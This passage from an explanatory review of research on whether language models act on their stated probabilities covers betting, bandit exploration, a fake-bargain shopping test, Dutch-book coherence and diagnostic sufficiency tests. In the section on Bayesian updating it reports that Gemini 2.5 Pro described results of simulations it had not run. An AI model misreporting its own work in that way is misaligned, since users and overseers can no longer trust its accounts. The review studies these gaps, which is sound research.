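| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.397 | 0.742 | 0.407 | 0.705 | 0.563 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.589 | 0.748 | −0.168 | 0.573 | 0.436 |
| Mistral Small | 0.345 | 0.806 | −0.467 | 1.000 | 0.421 |
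| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.164 | −0.891 | 0.224 | 0.988 | 0.039 |

GPT-4o averaged 0.836, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer and stronger model, averaged only 0.436. The GPT models had bet on the wrong side of most Metaculus questions, so a model's consistency in one kind of decision may be a poor guide to its consistency in another.

Much of the contrast between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from GPQA, which has 448 questions, or about 45 per bin. Without GPQA, their averages are 0.81 and 0.64, and on SimpleQA the two models score almost the same. Llama's average misleadingly suggests no relation because it combines a score of nearly +1 on the maths problems with one of nearly −1 on the short factual questions.

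The choice of confidence measure could reverse a result. For the three open models, the researchers also measured confidence by repeated sampling. Llama's score on SimpleQA was −0.891 with token probabilities but +0.636 with repeated sampling, and Mistral's on GPQA changed from −0.467 to +0.758. Someone who saw only the token probabilities would conclude that Llama gave way on the facts it was surest of, while the repeated answers alone would suggest that it behaved fairly sensibly.

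One reason to distrust the token probabilities is that the researchers obtained them by asking the model, after it had answered, whether its answer was true or false. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. This overconfidence could change the ranking only if it were larger for some answers than for others.

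A model may also be right to keep an answer it doubts. Suppose it assumes that users object to wrong answers four times as often as to right ones. An objection then reduces a confidence of 90% to 69%, and a confidence of 60% to 27%. But if the remaining 73% is divided among dozens of other answers, each with a small probability, the original is still the best guess, and a sensible model would repeat it. This matters most for open-ended questions such as those in SimpleQA.

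A high score is also ambiguous. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) uses an experiment on declining to answer to argue that a model's reported confidence mostly reflects how committed it is to an answer. If so, confidence might predict well whether the model will stick to an answer, but less well whether the answer is right.

### Does better calibration make models more consistent?

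Pal and colleagues compared each model's consistency with its task performance and its calibration, for every combination of experiment and confidence measure. The average correlation was 0.51 with task performance and 0.17 with calibration. They conclude that consistency is largely separate from calibration and that researchers should measure it directly.

The average of 0.17 combines different results from different experiments. In the betting experiment, the correlations between calibration and consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25 and averaged −0.09. In the search and challenge experiments, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 and averaged 0.44, not far below the 0.53 for task performance. The overall average is low because of the betting results, where the researchers measured consistency by the distance from the optimal bet, so oversized bets lowered a model's consistency score. With so few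 models, all of these differences are uncertain.

A simpler reason to expect a weak link is that calibration depends on the level of a model's confidence, while the search and challenge scores depend only on how the model ranks its answers by confidence. For example, a model might give 99% confidence to its best answers, which are right 80% of the time, and 95% to its worst, which are right 40% of the time. It would be badly calibrated but could still search and defer in exactly the right order.

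The comparison of confidence measures gives a similar result. Pal and colleagues converted the betting distances to a scale from −1 to +1 so that they could combine the experiments.

| Confidence measure | Average calibration error | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.428 | 0.472 |
| Written number | 0.127 | 0.361 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.117 | 0.614 |

Written confidence was far better calibrated than token probabilities, but it matched the models' actions less closely. A company that chose a confidence measure by calibration alone could therefore pick one that predicts its agent's behaviour badly.

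But the averages cover different tests. The researchers used written numbers only for betting and searching, repeated sampling only for challenges to the open models, and token probabilities for everything. Token probabilities averaged 0.56 across the seven models on challenges, which raised their overall average. If the paper weighted its three experiments equally, token probabilities averaged about 0.43 on betting and searching, compared with 0.36 for written numbers, so they still scored higher, but only slightly. The evidence for repeated sampling is stronger because the challenge experiment allows a direct comparison on the three open models, where repeated sampling averaged 0.61 and token probabilities averaged 0.41.

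### Prompts that made models more consistent

Pal and colleagues tried three additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They tested these only on the open models and only in the challenge experiment.

| Added instruction | Change in score, token probability | Change in score, repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about others | +0.056 | +0.120 |
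| End each response with a percentage confidence | +0.009 | +0.192 |
| Answer briefly, without step-by-step reasoning | +0.019 | +0.097 |

Asking the model for a percentage helped most. Its number was then part of the conversation when the user objected, so the model could take it into account. Yamin and colleagues used separate contexts to avoid this influence, but it would help a company that wants a consistent assistant.

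The evidence for the gain is weak, though. Most of the gain came from GPQA, where Llama's score rose by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.85. Without that dataset, the average gain from asking for a percentage falls from 0.19 to 0.08. Gemma's GPQA score was only 0.116 with the standard prompt, and all three additions raised it by 0.81 to 0.86, including the one that asked only for brevity. The three instructions differed but had almost the same large effect, so the original score may have been low by chance.

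### Working out the better option and choosing another

In all these experiments, the researchers measured confidence separately from the action, so the model's estimate could have changed in between. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by looking for a contradiction within a single response. It used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player faces several buttons with unknown average rewards and tries to collect as much as possible, here with 50 presses. Pressing the best button found so far earns a reasonable amount, but an untried button might be better.

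A well-known strategy, UCB (short for upper confidence bound), gives each button a value and always presses the button with the highest one. In a common version the value is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. After ten presses, a button with an average reward of 0.5 from nine presses has a value of 1.22. A button with a reward of 0.3 from its only press has a value of 2.45, so the strategy chooses it next. A button that the player has never pressed takes priority over both.

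Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this strategy, calculate the values and act on them. They counted the reasoning as correct if it identified the button that really had the highest value. The model played 64 games of 50 presses each. Its reasoning was correct 87% of the time according to the paper's text, or about 90% according to the figures in the paper's breakdown. Going by the breakdown, the model pressed the right button in only 24% of the cases with correct reasoning. In 64% of them, it made the "greedy" choice, the button with the highest value among those it had already tried. The paper calls this a knowing-doing gap.

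By these definitions, the greedy choice differs from the right one only when an untried button has the highest value, so the gap is mainly a failure to try new buttons. If the model never pressed a particular button, it could repeat the same mistake on dozens of turns, and each repeat would be counted. The 3,200 presses are therefore much weaker evidence than 3,200 independent decisions would be.

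The gap also has more to do with following an instruction than with acting on a belief. A high UCB value means a button is worth exploring, not that its next reward will be high. A model could calculate the value correctly but still expect more from a familiar button, and pressing that one would go against the strategy but fit the model's expectation. This can even help in a short game. With 20 buttons, the larger Gemma models lost less reward than UCB over 50 presses, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the limited number of steps. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that models trained to imitate UCB learned to outperform it by exploring less.

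Greediness still hurt the models' results in many of the games. With ten buttons, Gemma 2 2B tried only 40% of them on average, and the 9B and 27B versions tried 65%. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three tried about 25%. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when its reward was low. The researchers found similar biases in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, but they did not test the strongest models available.

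To reduce these failures, the researchers trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning. Each model wrote its reasoning and pressed a button, and the training made reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. Training lowered both models' regret, which is the reward they missed by not always pressing the best button. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. In histories with few repetitions, it copied the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70%. An extra reward during training for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.

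Schmied and colleagues describe this as narrowing the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the mismatch between reasoning and choice in the 27B model and trained the two smaller ones. The smaller models' lower regret and wider exploration show that training improved their play, but not how much more often a correct calculation led to the right press.

A simpler intervention supports the view that exploration was the main problem. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Schmied and colleagues report that Gemma 2 27B came close to UCB's performance when it had to try every button at the start. The model could use information well enough once it had some, but rarely chose to collect it.

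### Buying a suspicious bargain

Most of these experiments used small or old models. On 14 and 15 November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks ran a shopping test on nine current models, though it measured doubt much more loosely. Search Engine Journal republished his account. He sent the models on 6,156 shopping trips for Christmas presents, such as slippers or an air fryer. Each model could search ten listings, ask the user a question or buy.

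On 3,240 of the trips, one listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a quarter or a fifth of the price of the others. For example, a candle cost $6 when similar ones cost $24 to $40. The models bought the fake on 37% of these trips.

| Company | Top model | Middle model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus, 0% | Claude Sonnet, 57% | Claude Haiku, 60% |
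| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, 16% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol, 22% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 48% | GPT-6 Luna, 39% |

In 315 cases, a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of them (43%) it bought the fake anyway. Before buying a fake air fryer, Claude Sonnet wrote that the price "could be a trap" but that nothing in the data pointed to one. The count of 315 may miss some doubts, because some of the models do not show their reasoning.

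These remarks express doubt but don't give probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether a purchase was inconsistent with the model's confidence. Suppose a candle is worth $30 to the buyer and the cheapest ordinary one costs $24. Buying the ordinary candle leaves the buyer $6 better off. If p is the probability that the $6 listing is genuine, buying from it leaves them 30p − 6 dollars better off on average, which is more than $6 when p is above 0.4. A buyer could therefore be right to try the $6 listing even if they thought it was more likely fake than genuine. If the disappointment of a missing Christmas present were as bad as losing another $20, the threshold would rise to 0.64.

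The models' failure to ask is harder to justify, because a question would have taken almost no effort and the user might have preferred to avoid the risk. Across the 315 cases, the models asked only 10 questions, all about the size of the slippers. They may have learned in training not to interrupt users, or they may have written the doubt without giving it any weight in the decision. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

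The purchases also depended on more than how genuine the listing looked. The models bought the fake on 19% of trips when the user expressed no preference, 40% when they asked for the very best present and 53% when they asked for the best value. Asking for value is a reason to take more risk for a low price, so that difference could be rational. The effect of position is harder to justify. Manić changed the order of the listings on every trip, and the models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time otherwise.

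The shops and products were invented, and no money changed hands. According to *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a Russian-language report on the test, Manić accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, rather than through the companies' own apps, which may add further checks. The purchase rates therefore do not predict how often real shopping agents would fall for a fraud. A better test of the belief-action gap would ask each model for the probability that the listing was genuine, state what a failed purchase would cost, and then let the model choose.

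## Whether a model's stated probabilities agree with one another

The probability a model states for an event often changes considerably when the question is reworded. Comparing the model's action with its stated probability assumes that this probability would stay roughly the same. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. If the startup must either succeed or fail, the second answer implies an 85% chance of success, which contradicts the first.

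No single bet can fully match both answers, so some gap between belief and action is unavoidable. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the startup succeeds costs $0.80. Betting on failure is better if the chance of success is 70%, and betting on success is better if it is 85%, so either bet contradicts one of the answers. At a price of $0.50, both answers favour a bet on success, but the Kelly stakes, which are optimal under logarithmic utility, are 40% and 70% of the bettor's money, so the size of the bet can match only one answer.

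This could explain part of the mismatch in the Metaculus experiment. In their printed prompts, Pal and colleagues ask only whether an event will happen. Some of the bets on the wrong side may have matched the answer the model would have given if asked whether the event would not happen.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all at prices set by their own stated probabilities. In the startup case, a trader buys two contracts from the model: for $0.70, one that pays $1 if the startup succeeds, and for $0.15, one that pays $1 if it fails. The model collects $0.85 and must pay out $1 whatever happens, so it loses $0.15. If the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, the trader sells the contracts to the model instead. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses an example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for two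 outcomes, one of which must occur. The model pays $1.10 for the two contracts and gets $1 back.

This argument treats a stated probability as a price at which the model would buy or sell, as in de Finetti's definition. The studies below did not commit the models to trading at that price, so the "losses" only measure how badly the models' answers contradict one another.

De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could include all of its probabilities. Researchers can therefore check forecasts for coherence before the outcomes are known.

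### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this theorem to test 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, they gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and asked for probabilities for the next day's return on the same scale. The return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, not counting the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session.

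In one especially incoherent set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. With these probabilities as prices, a trader can buy a third of a contract on each of the narrow ranges and sell a third of a contract on the wide one. The profit is 0.0334/3, or about 0.011, wherever the return falls.

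With 14 events there are many possible combinations of bets, so Andrews and Sarkar used a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the stake on it, with a negative stake meaning a sale. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 if it does not. The trader's profit in range j is then

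Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The program chooses stakes that maximize the lowest of the four profits, while keeping Σ|bᵢ| at or below 1. If that maximum is zero, the answers are coherent.

The guaranteed profit also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. It equals the smallest amount by which the answers could be allowed to change, each up or down, so that they become coherent. In the stock example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent. The startup answers give a profit of 0.075 per dollar staked, and moving each by 7.5 points turns them into 77.5% and 22.5%.

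GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.002, meaning a largest correction of 0.2 percentage points. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199, or almost 20 points. The other models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between them. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be coherent and still badly wrong, as in Andrews and Sarkar's example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

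A few misread questions can produce a large profit, because the program searches for the worst contradictions. Suppose a model gives a 16% chance that a return will be below −1. When asked for the chance that the return will not be below −1, it may miss the "not" and answer 16% again. Those two answers alone allow a profit of 0.34 per dollar staked. A model could therefore score near 0.2 because of occasional misreadings like this, even if its other answers agree well.

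Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, the model on which Andrews and Sarkar ran their more detailed tests. It gave the same answer on all five attempts 95% of the time, so averaging the attempts helped only modestly. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a much larger effect and could raise its incoherence tenfold. One of the most damaging was a user's comment that their "gut says the probability is around 70%". The same comment appeared in questions about an event and about its opposite, so a model that moved towards 70% both times would contradict itself. Even a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the answers significantly less coherent.

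### Paired questions about success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama tested the startup type of contradiction directly. They wrote 60 pairs of questions about situations such as an exam, asking 16 models separately for the probability that a person passes and the probability that the person does not. Their score, called Skew, is

success − (100 − failure) = success + failure − 100,

with both answers in percentage points. Fourteen models had a positive average, and the other two were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are some of the results:

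| Model | Average Skew |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

A trader who sold GPT-5.4 both contracts in every pair would make about 10 cents a pair. Positive and negative scores cancel in the average, so a typical pair may be further from 100% than the average in the table.

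Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic, but the formula does not justify these labels, because swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that gives success 80% and failure 30% scores +10, and so does a model that gives success 30% and failure 80%. The startup answers score −15, which counts as pessimistic even though they give failure only a 15% chance. A positive score is better understood as a tendency to overstate the probability of whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama recognise this in GPT-5.4-mini, whose average was above 50% for both good and bad outcomes. They also conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimates good outcomes, but showing this would require knowing how likely the outcomes in these invented scenarios are.

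The contradictions arose only when a model had to estimate the probability itself, not when the scenario stated it (for example, as an acceptance rate of 25%).

The final stages of training also affected the models' stated probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs, by between 15 and 41 points. It is unclear whether the training changed the models' estimates or only the numbers they wrote.

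### One conversation or several

Models contradict themselves much less often when they answer all the questions in a single conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would get 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They checked whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 1, whether an event got the same probability when described differently, and whether a broader event got at least as high a probability as a narrower one. When the questions came in separate conversations, the models broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios, with few exceptions. In a single conversation, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Andrews and Sarkar saw the same pattern in GPT-OSS-120B, whose incoherence almost vanished when one prompt contained all 14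 events.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over between conversations. The single-conversation result is weaker evidence of a shared belief than it may seem, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 70% only has to subtract it from 100 to stay consistent. A model asked to bet in a new conversation can't see its earlier answer. Many experiments on belief-action gaps use separate conversations, where contradictions are most common.

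### Updating on new evidence

A model's probabilities should also fit together as it learns more. If an event has probability p before some evidence arrives (the prior), and the evidence has probability a when the event is true and b when it is false (the likelihoods), Bayes' rule gives the new probability (the posterior) as

ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

Suppose 30% of a group of patients have diabetes, and 80% of those with the disease and 20% of those without it have a high glucose reading. A patient with a high reading then has a 63% chance of having diabetes, since 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 0.63.

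In the first version of their paper, Pal and colleagues tested the seven models from their betting experiment in this way. They showed a model part of a patient's record and asked for the probability of diabetes, then showed it the rest and asked again. They also elicited the likelihoods and used them to calculate what the second answer should have been. The average squared difference between the calculated and actual answers was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A score of 0.25 could mean that every answer missed by 50 percentage points, or that a quarter of them missed by 100 points and the rest were exactly right. The paper gives the largest average difference as 30%, which is closer to the second case.

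For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra information. Overconfidence could produce this result even if the models learned something from the new measurements. For example, a forecaster who always says 1% or 99%, and is on the right side 70% of the time, gets a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

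The models in this experiment had to answer with a single letter, T or F, so they could not reason first. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning makes a large difference. They invented families of proteins, told models how likely each family was and how it tended to behave in experiments, and asked for new probabilities as results came in. The models updated badly without reasoning, but the newer open models came close to the exact answer when they could reason. When the calculation was too hard to do by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had not run, but it did well once it could run code.

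The prompt supplied all the probabilities, so that test mainly measured calculation. Filbry and colleagues also had models guess an animal from yes-or-no answers, and compared the models' updates with the likelihoods the models themselves had given. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Older models can do well too if the problem is easy. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and then that one of them had recently performed surgery. The models' updated probabilities were close to what their own priors and likelihoods implied. But they almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes the correct answer 100% whatever the prior. When Claude gave its likelihoods first,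 it answered 100% in all 210 sessions. When it gave them last, its median answer was 95%, which contradicted the 0% it then stated.

Following Bayes' rule does not guarantee better forecasts. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each deviated from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better task results. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world, in which case applying Bayes' rule to them exactly can make the results worse. Suppose two symptoms nearly always occur together, and each is four times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones. A model that treats the symptoms as independent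 will move from 50% to 94% on seeing both, but the right answer is close to 80%. A smaller update, closer to 80%, would be more accurate even though it would break Bayes' rule given the model's own likelihoods.

### Contradictory answers and orderly bets

A model whose stated probabilities contradict one another may still act consistently. The startup model could always act on its 70% and never on its 15%. It would then buy the success contract at any price below $0.70 and bet against success at any higher price. A researcher who asked only about success would find no gap between its stated probability and its bets. Yamin and colleagues examine the two kinds of consistency separately in medical tasks, and they also note that a decision maker can truly hold beliefs that break the rules of probability.

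It is also unclear whether a trader could take money from these models. A model offered both startup contracts in one conversation might well notice that it would receive $0.85 and owe $1, so the trader would probably have to make the two offers in separate conversations. Researchers could easily run that experiment, and it would show whether contradictory answers lead to contradictory bets.

Coherent answers are weak evidence of what a model will do. A model could give success 70% and failure 30% every time and still bet on whichever outcome the prompt mentioned first. Putting all the questions in one prompt would make its forecasts look better without changing any of its bets.

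## Tests that do not assume what the model wants

A model can give a patient a 30% chance of diabetes and then diagnose diabetes without contradicting itself, if it treats a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. If a missed case is three times as bad, diagnosing is the better choice whenever the probability is above 25%. The diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the model has an unusual preference or a belief other than the stated 30%.

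Bets raise the same problem. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept an offer when the prompt described it as a bet, and they note that risk aversion could make this rational. But if the bettor can choose the stake, risk aversion cannot explain a bet on the worse side, which adds risk and loses money on average. A risk-averse bettor who had to bet would put a small sum on the better side.

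A taste for risk could explain a bet that seems to contradict a stated belief. Suppose a bettor with $100 gives an event a 5% chance, and a Yes contract costs $0.10. Putting everything on Yes loses $50 on average but offers a 5% chance of $1,000. Someone whose utility is the square of the money they end up with would prefer that to putting everything on No, which offers a 95% chance of about $111. The utility function in Pal and colleagues' prompts rules out such preferences only if the model follows it.

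### Estimating preferences, or assuming less about them

Another approach is to infer the utility function from a model's choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many kinds of utility function to choices involving risk. If the best fit is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the model is risk-averse. According to the paper, the fitted function is evidence about a model's attitude to risk only if it predicts the model's choices well.

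A good fit in one setting may also fail in another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers a model's risk preferences from its choices between assets when it is shown their average returns and standard deviations. The paper cautions that these preferences may not describe the model's behaviour elsewhere, since people's attitudes to risk also vary across domains. A utility function estimated from investments would therefore be an unreliable basis for judging a medical diagnosis.

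*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) makes a weaker assumption, only that models prefer more money to less. The models decided whether to take on contracts for tasks they might fail. Under this assumption, the minimum probability of success at which a rational agent accepts a contract can depend on its attitude to risk and on how much it has already earned. The models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The assumption suits contracts, but a diagnosis has no equivalent of "more money is better" that covers both false positives and false negatives.

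In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask whether any rational agent, whatever outcomes it preferred, could believe a model's stated probabilities and still act as the model does. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, published this first version in February 2026 and later revised it as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

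### A rational agent that sometimes errs

Even a sensible decision maker doesn't always choose the best option, particularly when two options are almost equally good. The revised paper therefore uses a "perturbed utility maximizer", an agent that favours actions with higher expected utility but may choose among them partly at random. One can think of the agent as choosing how often to take each action, so as to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty that depends on the mix of actions. The penalty might be lowest when the agent takes every action equally often, which would stop it from always taking the best one.

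Let λₐ be the probability of taking action a, and let vₐ(b) be the expected utility of that action given the belief b. The agent chooses the probabilities that maximise

Σₐ λₐvₐ(b) − C(λ),

where C is the cost. Researchers do not need to know C or the utility function. They assume only that C is strictly convex, which ensures that each belief has a single best mix of actions.

In the kidney disease example, where a missed case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, the expected utility of testing exceeds that of not testing by 3p − 1. With a common choice of C, the agent tests with probability

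1 / (1 + e^(−(3p − 1)/k)),

where a larger k makes its choices more random. If k is 0.25, it tests 17% of the time at a belief of 20%, half the time at one third and 88% of the time at 50%.

The definition's one demanding requirement is that everything the agent knows about a patient can affect its action only by affecting its belief. If it gives two patients the same probability of illness, it must be equally likely to test each of them.

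### Sufficiency

This feature leads to a test. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. In a separate context, it diagnoses 40 of these patients as ill and clears the other 60.

| Action | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Cleared | 10 | 50 | 17% |

The stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet the model's actions separate sicker patients from healthier ones. If the model had chosen 40 patients using only the stated 30%, about 12 of them would have been ill. A difference as large as the one in the table would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so the action carries information missing from the stated probability.

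A stated probability is sufficient if it contains everything about the outcome that the action reveals. In symbols,

Pr(action | stated probability, outcome) = Pr(action | stated probability).

In the example, the model diagnosed 67% of the ill patients and only 29% of the healthy ones, so the condition fails.

No attitude to risk can explain this failure. A model that gives great weight to missed cases might diagnose all 100 patients, and one that gives great weight to false alarms might diagnose none, but neither weighting would help it find the ill patients in a group to whom it gave the same probability. The revised paper proves that this also holds under prospect theory, an account of human choice in which people feel losses more strongly than gains and give some probabilities too much weight. A model might treat 30% as though it were 45%, but it would do so for every patient in the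 group.

A model's actions could predict illness better than its stated probabilities alone if its preferences depend on the patient. Suppose it treats a missed illness as worse in older patients and so diagnoses them more readily. If its stated probabilities also underestimate the effect of age, then among patients it gives a 30% chance of illness, the older ones will be ill more often than the younger ones. Its actions would then help predict who is ill within that group, even though it was acting on the probabilities it stated.

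Miscalibration alone cannot make a model fail the test. If 60% of the group were actually ill, a model that acted only on its 30% estimate would still diagnose ill and healthy patients equally often. Recalibration cannot fix a failure either, because changing the whole group's estimate to 60% does not change which patients were diagnosed. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the models' answers, all the failures remained.

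### Monotonicity

Even if a stated probability is sufficient, the model might use it in a way that makes no sense, such as diagnosing many patients at 30%, few at 50% and many again at 70%. Monotonicity rules this out by requiring, when there are only two actions, that the share of patients the model diagnoses must not fall as the stated probability rises.

Allowing the model to defer, meaning to decline to decide, makes the condition less obvious. A sensible model might clear patients at low probabilities, defer in the middle and diagnose at high ones, so deferral would first become more common and then less. To deal with this, let dₐ be the utility of action a when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. For ordinary preferences, d is highest for diagnosing and lowest for clearing. If qₐ(p) is how often the agent takes action a at belief p, the average

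m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p)dₐ

must not fall as p rises.

The proof compares a belief p with a higher belief p′. At p, the agent must like its own mix of actions at least as well as the mix it uses at p′, after allowing for the costs. At p′ it must like the other mix at least as well. Adding these two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves

(p′ − p)(m(p′) − m(p)) ≥ 0,

so m(p′) cannot be below m(p).

To apply the test, Yamin and colleagues sort the cases into five bins by stated probability and find the share of each action in each bin. The shares might look like this:

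| Bin | Clear | Defer | Diagnose | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| Second | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0.325 |
| Middle | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.600 |
| Fourth | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.800 |
| Highest | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.925 |

The last column sets d to 0 for clearing, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing. Researchers don't know a model's real values of d, so they use a linear program to search for any values that make m rise from bin to bin. At least two actions must have different values, because an agent indifferent between all actions could take them in any pattern.

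If the search succeeds, some preference could explain how the model's actions change with its stated probabilities, but that preference may be absurd. A model that diagnosed illness in healthy patients and cleared ill ones would pass with the values of d reversed, as if it preferred wrong diagnoses. Wilder, one of the paper's co-authors, concedes in the blog post *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour. The tests can still rule out some behaviour because they fix the beliefs at the stated probabilities and let only the preferences vary. To rule out absurd preferences as well, a researcher would have to assume something about what the model wants, even if only that it prefers correct diagnoses.

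### What the two conditions can establish together

Yamin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and monotonicity are the only conditions this kind of data can test. If a model's answers satisfy both, one can construct a hypothetical agent that believes the stated probabilities, maximises some perturbed utility and produces the same combinations of stated probability, action and outcome.

The imaginary agent takes each action as often as the model did at each stated probability. Monotonicity guarantees that some utility function and cost make those frequencies optimal, though the cost may have to be slightly more general than in the original definition, to allow ties between mixes of actions. Sufficiency guarantees that the frequencies match the model's for both ill and healthy patients. Since the imaginary agent and the model would produce identical data, no further analysis of those data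 could show that the stated probabilities are not the model's beliefs.

The theorem covers only these three quantities. A researcher who also had the model's choices in several different decisions, or its internal activations, could test more.

### Four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since surpassed them all. Two of the four tasks used real data. The structural heart disease task used heart scans and electrocardiograms, and the diabetes task used a telephone health survey. The other two tasks, on fever in children and colic in crying infants, used probability models built by a leading expert in paediatric medicine.

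Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. The researchers asked for the probability of illness and for the decision in separate contexts. For the decision, they asked whether the model could make one, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a no to the first question as deferring. They did not specify in the prompt how bad each kind of error would be, so the models could apply their own preferences.

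All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test, but by widely varying amounts. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. Wilder says informally that strong models come "pretty close" to sufficiency, which is a fair description of GPT-5 with high reasoning on these tasks.

The first version of the paper measured the gap in the other direction. It predicted the model's action from the stated probability, then added the patient's true condition and recorded how much the prediction error fell.

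| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 4.2% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Colic | 14.8% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fever | 12.7% | 4.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |
| Diabetes | 2.8% | 0.2% | −2.4% | 12.3% |

On every task, GPT-5's stated probabilities left out less when it reasoned more. But Llama averaged 6.1% on this measure and GPT-5 with high reasoning averaged 5.2%, so the large difference between them in the revised paper depends partly on how the researchers measured the gap. No model was close to sufficiency on every task. DeepSeek had the largest gap in the table on fever and none on diabetes. A company that tested a model's probabilities on one medical question would therefore learn little about how they would perform on another.

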